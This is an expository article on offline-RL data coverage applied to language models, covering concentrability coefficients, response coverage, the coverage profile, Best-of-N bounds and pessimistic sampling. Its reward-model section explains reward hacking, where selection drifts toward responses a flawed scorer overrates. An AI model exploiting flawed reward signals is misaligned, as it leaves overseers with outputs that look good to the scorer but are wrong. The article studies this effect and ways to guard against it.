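# What data coverage means when the behavior policy is a pretrained language model

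## What is coverage, and what changes when a language model is the behavior policy?

In offline reinforcement learning, which studies how to learn good decisions from records of earlier ones, coverage describes how often the earlier decision-maker did what a better one would do. If a hospital has never prescribed a certain drug, nobody can learn from its files whether the drug works. If it prescribed the drug to one patient in ten, the files hold some evidence, but only a tenth of what they could have held. Theorists have recently applied the idea to language models, where the corresponding quantity is the probability that the model writes a good answer. This probability helps explain how much one can gain by sampling the model repeatedly or training it further with rewards.

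A language model differs from a hospital's prescribing habits in several ways. With a language model, "behavior policy", the term for the source of the records, can also refer to at least three different things.

### States, actions and policies

A reinforcement learning problem is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines one by a set of states (such as the position of a self-driving car or the health of a patient), a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

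A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, which is a repeating sequence of state, action and reward that ends after a number of steps called the horizon. The value of the policy is the average total reward of its trajectories. When a process has no fixed end, each further step multiplies the weight of a reward by a discount factor γ below 1, so later rewards count for less.

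A learner often cannot experiment freely. In clinical trials and online education, for example, people are part of the environment, accurate simulators of them are hard to build, and early mistakes do real harm (Jiang and Xie, 2025, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*). Offline reinforcement learning therefore works from a fixed dataset. The behavior policy, or logging policy, is the policy that produced the data. The target policy is the one somebody wants to learn, evaluate or compete with. When the state is the full recorded history, the behavior policy's probability of an action is the propensity score from causal inference, which is the probability of a treatment given the patient's history (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*).

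Jiang and Xie explain the difficulty by comparing it with classification. You can score any classifier on the same set of labelled pictures, because whether a picture shows a cat does not depend on the classifier's guess. But a log of decisions contains only what followed the behavior policy's actions. A target policy that acts differently would have met other situations and earned other rewards.

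How much we can learn about the target policy from the log depends on how often the two policies reach the same states and take the same actions there, which we measure using occupancy. For a process with a fixed horizon, *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) defines the occupancy of a state and action as the probability that a trajectory of the policy passes through them. With discounting, occupancy is the sum of the probabilities of being there at each step, weighted by γ to the power of the step number and multiplied by 1 − γ so that the occupancies of all states and actions add up to one. A policy that would act correctly in some state still has zero occupancy there if it never reaches that state.

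### The concentrability coefficient

The concentrability coefficient compares the occupancies of two policies at the point where the comparison looks worst:

$$C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\text{target}}(s,a)}{d^{\text{behavior}}(s,a)}$$

Here *d* is the occupancy and the maximum runs over all states *s* and actions *a*. The ratio counts as zero for state-action pairs that neither policy visits and is infinite for pairs that only the target policy visits. The coefficient cannot fall below 1, because both occupancies add up to the same total, so the target's cannot be smaller than the behavior policy's everywhere. Small values mean good coverage. Chen, Chi and colleagues remark that when the coefficient is close to 1, the data are close to an expert's, and imitating them may be enough.

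The simplest example has one state and one decision. The target policy always takes the right action, while the behavior policy takes it one time in ten. Their occupancies for that action are 1 and 0.1, so the coverage coefficient is 10. If each trial of an action returns its true value plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, estimating the right action's value to within about 0.1 takes some 100 trials. An expert's log would supply them in 100 records, but the behavior policy's log needs about 1,000, because nine in ten of its records are of other actions.

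Chen, Chi and colleagues prove a guarantee of the same shape for a cautious method that marks down rarely tried actions. With *N* records and *A* possible actions, the chosen action falls short of the best one by at most

$$4\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(4A/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that *N* is at least 8*C* log(2/δ). The coefficient and the number of records enter this bound only as the quotient *C*/*N*, so a coefficient ten times as large costs ten times as much data. The method does not need to know *C* in advance.

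With a second decision, coverage also depends on which actions lead to which states. Suppose that only the right first action leads to a certain second state, and that the behavior policy again chooses the right action there one time in ten. It then makes both choices correctly in one run out of a hundred, while the target policy does so in every run, so the coefficient rises to 100. If both first actions lead to the same second state, the ratio there is only 10, because runs that began with the wrong action still provide evidence about the second decision. Over many steps, this merging of paths can make an exponential difference, as Jia and colleagues show.

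For longer processes with *S* states, Chen, Chi and colleagues give a sufficient number of records on the order of

$$\frac{S\,C}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

for coming within ε of the best value, up to logarithmic factors. It is again proportional to *C*. The factor *S* does no harm in a small problem. For text it is hopeless, since nearly every passage is a state of its own, and a useful theory of language models has to get its bounds without counting states.

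### Covering one policy or all of them

The coefficient is defined for a particular target policy. The single-policy version uses one policy of interest, usually the best one, while the all-policy version takes the largest coefficient over every policy under consideration. A learner that picks the policy with the highest estimated value can end up choosing any policy whose value it overestimates, and ruling that out requires decent data on all of them. A pessimistic learner, which ranks policies by a lower confidence bound on their value, can work with only single-policy coverage. Jiang and Xie show that the covered policy need not be optimal, because the guarantee holds against whichever comparator policy the data cover.

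All-policy coverage is hard to satisfy. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, illustrates this with the game of Go, where almost every position can be reached by some policy. A dataset spread evenly over all positions and moves would technically satisfy the condition, but its coefficient would grow with the number of positions. Jiang and Xie describe a case in which no dataset can keep the coefficient small. Each sequence of actions follows its own branch of a tree, and the branches never rejoin. With *A* actions and *H* steps, the tree has *A* to the power *H* leaves. The behavior policy's probabilities over the leaves add up to one, so at least one leaf receives no more than an equal share. The policy that always goes to that leaf has a coefficient of at least *A* to the power *H*, which is already more than a million with two actions and twenty steps. Writing text token by token (a token is a word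 or a piece of one) produces exactly such a tree, because two different beginnings never become the same text. For language models, then, only some form of single-policy coverage could hold.

The coefficient is infinite when the target policy sometimes takes an action that the behavior policy never takes in that state. Two environments could then differ only in what follows that action, with a reward in one and damage in the other. Both would produce the same log, however long, so no method could tell from the log which environment it came from. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, states that an infinite coefficient rules out consistent improvement unless one makes further assumptions. For instance, if an action's value depends on a few known features, it can be estimated from other actions with the same features.

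A finite coefficient doesn't guarantee success either. Che lists combinations of conditions under which coverage holds but no algorithm can solve every problem with a reasonable amount of data. In one of them, the data cover all policies, and the functions available for estimating values can represent the value of every policy. These conditions become sufficient when the data are whole trajectories from a behavior policy instead of separately drawn steps. Coverage determines whether the relevant evidence exists, but learning a good policy from that evidence also requires conditions on the estimator.

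### What a language model changes

A language model is a policy over text. Each token can be treated as an action, with everything written so far as the state. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the prompt as the state and the complete response as a single action. Under both views, the language model setting differs from the hospital example in four ways.

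Anyone who has the model can compute the probability it assigns to a given response. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives the standard formula, which multiplies the probabilities of the response's tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. In ordinary offline reinforcement learning, the behavior policy may be unknown. Jiang and Xie call the concentrability coefficient generally inaccessible even when the policy is known, because occupancy depends on how the environment responds. Plain text generation has essentially no environment, since the next state is the old text plus one token, but the difficulty returns when the model acts through tools. Even for plain text, the formula only gives the probability of a particular response. The probability that the model writes a good response is a sum over all good responses, and nobody can list them all.

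One can also draw more responses from a language model whenever compute allows, whereas a hospital's log has a fixed length. Steier contrasts coverage that a learner inherits from a log with coverage that it creates by exploring. The coverage of a base model, the pretrained model from which sampling or further training starts, lies between the two. Drawing more samples gives more evidence about what the model already tends to write but doesn't change those tendencies.

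The action set is also very large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of a hundred tokens. In a classical problem with a handful of actions, a little random experimentation covers all of them, and Jiang and Xie note that recommendation systems often add some for this reason. With a language model, random strings would cover almost no good responses. If the model does cover them, it is because training has concentrated its probability on a minute fraction of all strings, so coverage depends heavily on which strings those are.

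Finally, pretraining text carries no reward labels, whereas a record in offline reinforcement learning typically contains a state, an action, a reward and a next state. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) treats pretraining data as prompts and the texts that followed them, and the model learns to make those texts probable. The paper lists this among its simplifications, since real corpora are not divided into prompts and responses. A reward appears only later, together with a task, and marks success or failure. A pretraining corpus thus resembles a huge collection of unlabeled demonstrations of very mixed quality.

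### Three candidates for the behavior policy

If the behavior policy is whatever produced the data, then it depends on which data we mean. People and programs wrote the pretraining corpus. The base model produces the responses that a user or a training algorithm samples from it. An agent, which is a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line, produces the logs of its own runs. These three behavior policies differ in almost everything that matters for coverage.

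| Candidate | Can one compute its probabilities? | Can one draw more data from it? | Do rewards come with the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The distribution behind the corpus | Generally no | Only by collecting more text | No |
| The base model as a sampler | Yes, for any given response | Yes, at the cost of computation | Only if a verifier or other scorer supplies them |
| The agent whose runs someone logged | Only if the log records them or the same model is still available | Only by running it again, in an environment that may have changed | Often for the run as a whole, if someone checked the result |

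Chen, Huang and colleagues stress that comparisons between the corpus distribution and the model cannot be estimated in general, because the probability that the corpus distribution gives to a text is unknown (the "no" in the first row). The exception is distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs and the teacher's probabilities are available.

These candidates can behave differently, though they are easy to confuse. A corpus in which one proof in ten is correct may not produce a base model that writes correct proofs one time in ten, and an agent built on that model may behave differently again. If the agent's operators have turned off randomness so that it always takes its most probable action, its logs contain only one action for each situation. The coverage coefficient is then infinite for any target policy that takes a different action in one of those situations, even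 if the base model covers that policy well.

Why next-token prediction should produce coverage is a question about the corpus distribution and how faithfully the base model reproduces it. Three other questions concern the base model as a sampler: whether its probability of a good response can count as coverage, whether sampling can measure that probability, and whether reinforcement learning goes beyond it. During reinforcement learning, the sampler also changes because training algorithms draw responses from the current model, and Huang and colleagues show that its coverage can change as well. Work on training systems, such as *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training*, therefore uses "behavior policy" for the copy of the model that generated the current batch of responses. When a new agent is judged from an old agent's logs, the behavior policy is the old agent, and the same holds for the guarantees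 that pessimism can give from such logs. How to define coverage for tool use, and whether a shorter description of the situation makes it usable, are questions about both the base model and the logged agent.

### Finding a good response and knowing what an action is worth

In the example where the right action is taken one time in ten, finding that action takes far less data than estimating its value. If a verifier, a procedure that tells whether a response succeeded, checks every attempt, it takes ten attempts on average to find a good response, and the search can then stop. Estimating the action's value to within 0.1 from noisy outcomes in a log took about 1,000 records, although the action's probability was the same. Coverage for finding requires that a good response appear at least once and that something can recognize it. Coverage for evaluating requires enough labelled outcomes of an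 action to average out the noise, and it requires them for whichever policy is being evaluated, even a bad one.

Results on language models mostly concern finding. Best-of-N, the method that Huang and colleagues take as their point of comparison, draws N responses and returns the one with the highest reward, which presupposes that the reward of every draw is available. Reinforcement learning that rewards only success also depends on finding, because a batch without a single success gives it nothing to reinforce. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a small demonstration with one problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. A model that had first learned the correct derivation quickly reached about 85% exact matches under such training, while the unmodified model stalled near 10%. One problem cannot show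 how much initial probability is enough, but the direction agrees with the theory. (Some papers on repeated sampling use "coverage" for the share of problems that at least one of several attempts solves. That is a success rate on a set of problems and no comparison of two policies.)

Without a verifier, a response's probability under the model does not show whether the response is good, since a fluent wrong answer can easily be more probable than the right one. Judging responses then requires evidence about outcomes, and excellent coverage of the best action does not provide that evidence for the others. Chen, Chi and colleagues give an example in which two actions are worth 1 and 0, and each trial adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. The log holds a great many trials of the better action and exactly one of the worse, so the concentrability coefficient for the best policy is very close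 to 1. Yet a learner that picks the action with the higher average picks the worthless one at least 7.5% of the time, however long the log. This is because the better action's average falls slightly below 1 half the time, and the single trial of the other action exceeds 1 with a probability of at least 15%. A pessimistic learner with enough data will usually avoid the mistake, but it still doesn't learn what the rare action is worth. Much the same problem arises when an agent's log shows that an unusual command worked the one time the agent tried it.

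## How can the probability of a good response count as coverage?

If a perfect verifier checks every response, the only difficulty is finding a good one. For a single prompt on which the base model succeeds with probability *p*, the smallest concentrability coefficient a perfect policy can have is 1/*p*. Any perfect policy must place a total probability of 1 on responses to which the base model gives only *p*, so it must make at least one of them at least 1/*p* times as likely. The perfect policy closest to the base model reaches this minimum. It writes the correct responses in the same proportions as the base model and never writes a wrong one, which makes each correct response exactly 1/*p* times as likely.

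### Response coverage

Huang and colleagues average this quantity over prompts and call the result response coverage:

$$C_{\text{resp}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x \mid x)}\right]$$

Here *x* is a prompt, π is the model, and the set in the denominator contains the responses that earn the highest possible reward for that prompt. If *p* is the probability of drawing one of these responses, the fraction is 1/*p*, which is also the average number of draws until the first success. One draw is always needed, a second with probability 1 − *p*, a third with probability (1 − *p*)², and these terms add up to 1/*p*. A large value therefore means a long search, so despite the name, a model with a response coverage of 1,000 covers good responses poorly.

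Suppose there are three equally frequent prompts, which the model solves with probability 0.5 (easy), 0.1 (medium) and 0.001 (hard). It needs an average of 2, 10 and 1,000 draws to solve them, so response coverage is 1,012/3, or about 337. The hard prompt accounts for almost 99% of the total, which is why response coverage is so much higher than the five draws that the model's average success rate of 20% would suggest. If the model learned to solve the medium prompt every time, response coverage would fall only to 334, whereas raising the hard prompt's probability from 0.001 to 0.002 would reduce it to 171.

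The definition counts only responses with the highest possible reward. This is natural for a mathematics problem with a known answer, but harsh for an essay graded from 0 to 100, because a model that always earns 99 has infinite response coverage.

### How often Best-of-N fails

With a perfect verifier, Best-of-N fails on a prompt only if all N responses are wrong. The draws are independent, so this happens with probability (1 − *p*)^N. Two elementary inequalities turn this into a statement about response coverage. First, 1 − *p* is at most e^(−*p*), so the failure probability is at most e^(−*pN*). Second, e^(−*u*) is at most 1/*u* for every positive *u*. Averaging over prompts gives the bound that Huang and colleagues use:

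$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(1-p_x)^N\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{p_x N}\right] = \frac{C_{\text{resp}}}{N}$$

Drawing C/ε responses per prompt is therefore enough to keep the probability of failure at or below ε. In the example, Best-of-100 practically never fails on the easy and medium prompts but fails on the hard one 90% of the time, so its overall failure rate is about 30%. The bound on that rate is 337/100, or 3.37, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

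| Draws per prompt | Actual failure rate | Bound C/N | Coverage profile at N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 337 | 1 |
| 5 | 54% | 67 | 2/3 |
| 100 | 30% | 3.37 | 1/3 |
| 500 | 20% | 0.67 | 1/3 |
| 3,500 | 1% | 0.10 | 0 |

(The last column is for the coverage profile, defined below.) The bound guarantees a failure rate of 1% only after about 33,700 draws per prompt, but 3,500 are enough. Some of this slack can be removed by dividing the bound by 2.7, because e^(−*u*) is also at most 1/(e*u*). The bound can't be tightened by any further constant factor. At 1,000 draws, the tightened bound is 12.4% and the actual failure rate is 12.3%.

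The main problem is using one number to summarize all prompts. If we add a fourth prompt that the model never solves, response coverage becomes infinite and the bound is useless for every N, even though Best-of-100 still succeeds on more than half of the runs.

### The coverage profile

Chen and colleagues replace the average by a whole curve. Their coverage profile compares a model with a reference distribution over responses, which can be the distribution behind the pretraining corpus or a policy that does well at some task:

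$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = \Pr_{x,\; y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

The profile is the probability that, for a randomly drawn prompt, a response drawn from the reference is at least N times less likely under the model than under the reference. It falls as N grows. Large values are bad here too, because they mean that N draws from the model are likely to miss much of what the reference would write.

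If the reference is the perfect policy closest to the model, the ratios for the three prompts are 2, 10 and 1,000. At N = 100, only the hard prompt's ratio exceeds the threshold, so the profile is one third, close to the actual failure rate of 30%. This means that a third of the prompts are unlikely to yield a good response within about 100 draws. Including the fourth, unsolvable prompt raises the profile at N = 100 to one half and the actual failure rate to 48%.

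With this choice of reference, response coverage is the area under the coverage profile. In the example, the profile is 1 up to N = 2, two thirds from there to 10, and one third from 10 to 1,000, so the area is about 337. The stretch from 10 to 1,000 makes up nearly all of that area, although it concerns a single prompt. Someone who can take only 100 draws doesn't need to know how far past 100 the stretch extends.

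The KL divergence between the reference and the model is the average logarithm of the same ratios (about 3.3 in the example). Chen and colleagues point out that an average can hide what happens in the tail. They trained small transformers to find paths through graphs, using data from a distribution they constructed, and compared checkpoints from one training run. The KL divergence and the profile predicted about equally well whether at least one of N attempts would succeed when N was small, but the profile was the better predictor for larger N. This was a toy task, and the largest N was 12.

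### Why the profile is sufficient and necessary

Chen and colleagues prove that a good profile guarantees success. Take any comparator policy for the task and any threshold M at which the profile of that comparator is at most one half. If N is at least 2M log(1/ε), then Best-of-N earns an average reward that falls short of the comparator's by at most

$$\text{Cov}_M(\pi_{\text{task}} \,\|\, \pi) + \varepsilon$$

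for rewards between 0 and 1. The result rests on a lemma from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, and the idea behind it is quite intuitive. Imagine a second procedure that looks at the same N draws in order and accepts each one with a probability proportional to the ratio between comparator and model, divided by M and capped at 1. The accepted response is distributed almost as if the comparator had written it. The exceptions are responses whose ratio exceeds M, which the procedure cannot accept often enough, and the profile limits how much these matter. Each draw is accepted with a probability of at least 1/(2M), so after 2M log(1/ε) draws the chance that none has been accepted is at most ε. Nobody runs this procedure. It serves only for comparison, because Best-of-N picks the highest reward among the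 same draws and so cannot do worse.

For the three prompts, with M = 11 and N = 100, the profile at M is one third and ε is about 0.01. The theorem therefore limits the failure rate to 34%, where the bound from response coverage gave no useful limit. At 3,500 draws, however, response coverage gives the tighter bound, 10% compared with about 17% at best from the theorem. The actual failure rate there is 1%.

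Conversely, a bad profile means that Best-of-N fails on some task. Chen and colleagues prove this by constructing, for every model, comparator and N of at least 2, a reward on which Best-of-N falls short of the comparator by at least half the profile at 2N. The reward is 1 for responses that the model makes at least 2N times less likely than the comparator does, and 0 for all others. One draw from the model is then at most 1/(2N) as likely to be rewarded as one draw from the comparator, so N draws together are at most half as likely to include a rewarded response. In the example, the profile at 200 is one third, so Best-of-100 must fail at least one time in six. Together, the two theorems place the failure rate between 17% and 34%.

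"Necessary" holds only in this worst-case sense, and the choice of comparator matters. Suppose the medium prompt has ten correct proofs, each with probability 0.01, and the comparator always writes the same one. Its ratio on that prompt is then 100 instead of 10, and the profile at 100 rises to two thirds. With a verifier that accepts any correct proof, Best-of-50 still fails on the medium prompt only about once in 200 runs. The theorem's bad reward accepts only the comparator's proof, and Best-of-50 fails 60% of the time under that reward. A bad profile relative to one particular solver therefore doesn't show that the model is bad at the task, unless the reward depends on features that the solver's responses have and the model's lack.

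### From the corpus to the task

Pretraining fits a model to the corpus distribution, whereas success at a task depends on how well the model covers a policy that is good at that task. Chen and colleagues prove a chain rule that connects the two:

$$\text{Cov}_{KM}(\pi_{\text{task}} \,\|\, \pi) \;\le\; K \cdot \text{Cov}_M(\pi_{\text{corpus}} \,\|\, \pi) + \text{Cov}_K(\pi_{\text{task}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{corpus}})$$

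The proof splits the responses that the model undercovers into two groups. If a response is more than KM times as likely under the task policy as under the model, then it is either more than K times as likely under the task policy as in the corpus, or more than M times as likely in the corpus as under the model. The last term accounts for the first group and the middle term for the second. The middle term has a factor of K because responses that are rare in the corpus can be up to K times more common under the task policy.

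In the paper's example, the corpus distribution gives a correct response 10% of the time. The task policy can then be the corpus distribution restricted to correct responses. It gives any response at most 10 times its corpus probability, so the last term disappears with K = 10. If the profile relative to the corpus is ε at N/10, the error on the task at N is about 10ε. For example, suppose 1% of corpus responses are at least 20 times less likely under the model than under the corpus distribution. Then the task policy's profile at 200 is at most 10%.

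The factor of 10 arises because the missing 1% could consist entirely of correct responses, in which case the model would miss a tenth of them. If the model missed 10% of the corpus distribution, it could miss every correct response, and the bound would guarantee nothing. For a skill that appears in one corpus response in a thousand, the profile must be well below one in a thousand before the chain rule guarantees anything. This guarantee therefore requires a much closer fit to the corpus for rare skills than for common ones. The argument also assumes that the corpus contains good responses to the task, as Chen and colleagues state.

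### When the scorer makes mistakes

So far the verifier has been perfect. For most uses of language models there is none, and one relies on a reward model, which is a network trained to predict how good people or a checker would find a response. Huang and colleagues analyze this case in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. They fix a prompt and measure the reward model's error by its mean square under the base model:

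$$e^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[(\hat r(x,y) - r(x,y))^2\big]$$

where *r* is the true reward and the hat marks the estimate. The average runs over the base model's own responses because those are usually what the reward model was trained on. A small *e* still leaves room for gross errors on responses that the base model seldom writes.

On the medium prompt, one response in ten is correct. Suppose the reward model gives 0.99 to correct responses and 0 to wrong ones, except for one odd kind of wrong response, which it gives 1 and which the base model writes once in a thousand draws. The reward model's mean squared error is only about 0.001, but best-of-N returns the odd response whenever it draws one. Success rises from 10% with one draw to 65% with ten, peaks at 95% with about 44, then falls to 90% with 100 and 37% with 1,000. With 10,000 draws, the result is almost always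 wrong. This is called reward hacking or overoptimization.

Whether this rise and fall occurs depends on the reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four patterns as selection becomes stronger: the true reward may keep rising, keep falling, fall and then rise, or rise and then fall. In the last case, the paper calls the amount of selection that gives the highest true reward the hacking threshold.

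#### Which coefficient enters

Two coverage coefficients matter in the analysis of Huang and colleagues. One is the largest ratio between comparator and base model, which is the concentrability coefficient for a single prompt. The other is the average ratio, taken over the comparator's responses:

$$C_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The average can be exponentially smaller than the maximum. But both equal 1/*p* when each response is either right or wrong and the comparator is the perfect policy closest to the base model.

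The average coefficient limits how well any selection method can do. Huang and colleagues show that for any method and any admissible value C of at least 16, there are a true reward, a reward model with error *e* and a comparator with a coefficient of at most C for which the method falls short by at least a quarter of *e*√C. On the hard prompt, for example, only one response in a thousand has a true reward other than 0, so a reward model that gives 0 to everything has a mean squared error of just 0.001 but provides no information about which response to choose. Here *e*√C equals 1, the full range of the reward. More draws can make up for poor coverage when the verifier is perfect, but with an imperfect reward model, poor coverage also multiplies the effect of the errors, and no amount of computation removes that effect.

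For Best-of-N with rewards between 0 and 1, the paper's bound on the shortfall is, up to constant factors,

$$\frac{C_{\text{avg}} \log(1/e)}{N} + e\sqrt{N}$$

once N is large enough compared with the coefficient. The first term is the cost of not having drawn a good response yet. The second is the cost of selecting by a flawed score. Best-of-N can only return what it has drawn, so it makes no response more than N times as likely as the base model does, and errors that average *e* under the base model can grow by a factor of √N at most. One number thus has two opposite jobs, since a large N finds good responses and a small N protects against errors. Even with the best compromise, the shortfall in the worst case is of the order *e*^(2/3), while the lower limit for all methods is of the order *e*. For an *e* of 0.01 and good coverage, this is the difference between roughly 0.05 and 0.01.

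If the largest ratio is also moderate, well-tuned Best-of-N reaches the order *e*. This applies to tasks with right and wrong answers, where the two coefficients are equal.

#### Pessimistic sampling

InferenceTimePessimism, the algorithm that Huang and colleagues propose, separates the two jobs. A second parameter, β, controls the caution, so N only needs to be large enough. The algorithm aims for the distribution that maximizes the estimated reward minus β times a penalty for departing from the base model. The penalty is the χ² divergence, which is half the amount by which the average coefficient exceeds one. This penalty is sensible because the same quantity limits how much the reward model can overrate a policy on average. The algorithm is pessimistic in the sense used in offline reinforcement learning, because it discounts a high score more when the base model gives less coverage to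 that way of responding.

In practice the algorithm draws N responses and gives each a weight of (score − λ)/β, or zero if its score is below λ. It chooses the cutoff λ from the scores so that the weights average to 1. It then goes through the responses, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

On the medium prompt with the odd wrong responses, β = 0.1 puts λ at 0. Correct responses get a weight of 9.9, and the odd ones, which score higher, get a weight of 10. Because these weights are so close, the odd responses remain about a hundred times rarer than correct ones. The algorithm succeeds 99% of the time, and more draws don't change that. Best-of-N never got beyond 95%. The result depends on β. With β = 1, the algorithm stays so close to the base model that it succeeds only 19% of the time, and with β = 0.0001, it is greedy enough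 that success drops to 89%.

The guarantee has the same trade-off in it. Up to constants, the shortfall is at most

$$e\sqrt{C_{\text{avg}}} + \beta\, C_{\text{avg}} + \frac{e^2}{\beta}$$

and for β = *e*/√C all three terms are equal, so the algorithm matches the lower limit. This takes on the order of √C/*e* draws, up to logarithms, and no method can do with fewer than about 1/*e*. Once N is large enough, the bound holds for every larger N as well. The drawback is that the right β depends on the coverage coefficient and on the reward model's error, and a user typically knows neither.

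The more familiar KL penalty weights responses by an exponential function of the score, which can give a few high-scoring responses enormous weight. Huang and colleagues note that sometimes no choice of β achieves the guarantee, and that rejection sampling from the resulting distribution can take exponentially many draws.

### What happened in experiments

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (MATH) and college questions in mathematics and chemistry from MMLU, with several small base models and four reward models. They drew about 20,000 responses per prompt and compared the methods at a budget of 8,192 draws. The following figures show the percent change in accuracy relative to the base model's, for Mistral-7B with the smallest and the largest of the reward models.

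| Task | Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | OASST (smallest) | −12 | +4 |
| GSM8K | ArmoRM (largest) | +64 | +53 |
| MATH | OASST (smallest) | −20 | +10 |
| MATH | ArmoRM (largest) | +102 | +91 |

With the weak reward model, Best-of-N made the answers worse than no selection, and pessimism prevented this. With the strong one, pessimism reduced accuracy. The comparison somewhat favors the pessimistic method, because the researchers used the best β in each case but did not tune N for Best-of-N. They report that the two methods perform similarly when N is tuned, and suspect this is because all three tasks have right and wrong answers, for which the theory predicts little difference. The experiments therefore support the claim that pessimism protects against too large an N. They hardly test the claim that it can beat Best-of-N with the best N, which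 would require tasks with graded rewards.

Later work has weakened the case for this algorithm. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026), the latter an author of both papers, observe that tuned Best-of-N mostly did better in those experiments or needed fewer draws. They also question how the earlier theory measures success. Reward models usually learn from pairwise comparisons, so only the order of their scores is meaningful, yet doubling every score changes the mean squared error. Sriraman and Block instead measure how often the returned response beats one from the base model, and how often the reward model misranks two of the base model's responses. By these measures, tuned Best-of-N is optimal and the χ² method can be arbitrarily worse. Reward hacking remains a problem at large N, and the variant they propose to address it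 penalizes only responses that selection makes more than M times as likely as they are under the base model. The coverage profile is an upper bound on that penalty. The dispute is about which measure of coverage to penalize; both sides agree that a flawed score becomes dangerous when selection moves far outside the base model's usual responses.

Whether caution helps may also depend on the prompt. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) derives a bound that contains the same average coefficient, but also considers how the scores are distributed near the top. Its analysis favors a greedy choice when very high scores are rare and a pessimistic one when many responses score near the maximum. The method estimates the shape of the distribution for each prompt and adjusts the penalty to fit. The paper reports better results than with either fixed strategy on mathematics, multiple-choice questions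 and human preferences.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, criticize the χ² penalty for treating all unusual responses alike, including those that are unusual because they are good. They instead estimate the reward model's uncertainty for each response by training a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses from the base model. When the network reproduces them badly, the response is probably unlike those the reward model can score reliably, and the method lowers its score in proportion to the error. In tests with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, ordinary Best-of-N accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 draws. With the correction, it peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512. Their proof covers only a simplified linear setting.

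One of their comparisons shows that the reward model itself can make selection worse. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Best-of-512 with the reward model got 1.7% right, and the correction raised this to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the response that looked most typical gave 22.1%, even though the small network was trained only on GSM8K problems and can't have learned much about these tasks either. The reward model's scores were harmful on these tasks, and a penalty that still gives such scores some weight can limit the damage but not undo it.

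## Why would next-token prediction produce coverage, and when would it not?

The chain rule splits coverage of a task into two requirements. The model must reproduce the corpus distribution closely, and the corpus distribution must give good responses some probability. Pretraining can help only with the first. It trains the model to predict each next token of the corpus. The log probabilities of the tokens add up to the log probability of the whole text, so this amounts to maximum likelihood, which means choosing the model that makes the training texts most probable. This objective doesn't include tasks, rewards or repeated sampling, but Chen and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions it tends to produce a good coverage profile, a result they call the coverage principle.

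### Why a low prediction error is not enough

Developers usually track pretraining by its cross-entropy, the average negative log probability that the model gives to real text. Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence between the corpus distribution and the model plus a constant, the unpredictability of the text itself. An obvious argument for coverage is therefore that training lowers the KL divergence and that a low KL divergence implies a good profile. The second step is true in the following form, for N greater than *e*:

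$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi_{\text{corpus}} \,\|\, \pi) \;\le\; \frac{\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{corpus}} \,\|\, \pi)}{\log(N/e)}$$

The KL divergence is an average of log ratios, and every response that the model undercovers by a factor of N or more has a log ratio of at least log N. The other responses can have negative log ratios, but they lower the average by no more than the undercovered share. The KL divergence is therefore at least the undercovered share times log(N/*e*), which is log N − 1.

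KL divergence accumulates over the tokens of a response. Suppose a model is off by 0.01 nats (units of the natural logarithm) per token, so that it gives the actual next token about 1% too little probability on average. Over 100 tokens this adds up to 1 nat, and the bound guarantees a profile of 10% at N = e^11, or about 60,000 draws. Over 1,000 tokens, or about two pages, it adds up to 10 nats, and the same guarantee takes e^101 draws, a number with 44 digits. The bound is therefore useless for a response of that length, even though the model's average error per token is small.

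A model with a KL divergence of 10 nats may or may not have coverage as poor as the bound allows. If every response had a log ratio of 10, the profile would fall to zero just above N = 22,026. If instead one response in a hundred had a log ratio of 1,000 and the rest had log ratios near zero, the KL divergence would still be about 10, but the profile would be only 1% from N = 2 up to any practical number of draws. The bound must also hold in the worst case, in which a tenth of all responses have a log ratio of about 100. Chen and colleagues show that the bound is nearly exact for some pairs of distributions, so improving on it requires some fact about how training selects the model.

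More data doesn't remove the dependence on length either. Chen and colleagues construct a one-parameter class of models in which, for any method of picking a model from *n* training responses of *H* tokens, some corpus distribution leaves a KL divergence of at least *H*/(4*n*) with probability at least one quarter. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) prove more generally, in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, that the part of the KL divergence due to limited data must grow in proportion to length, and they give matching upper bounds. A guarantee for long responses therefore can't rely on bounding the KL divergence.

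### Missing mass

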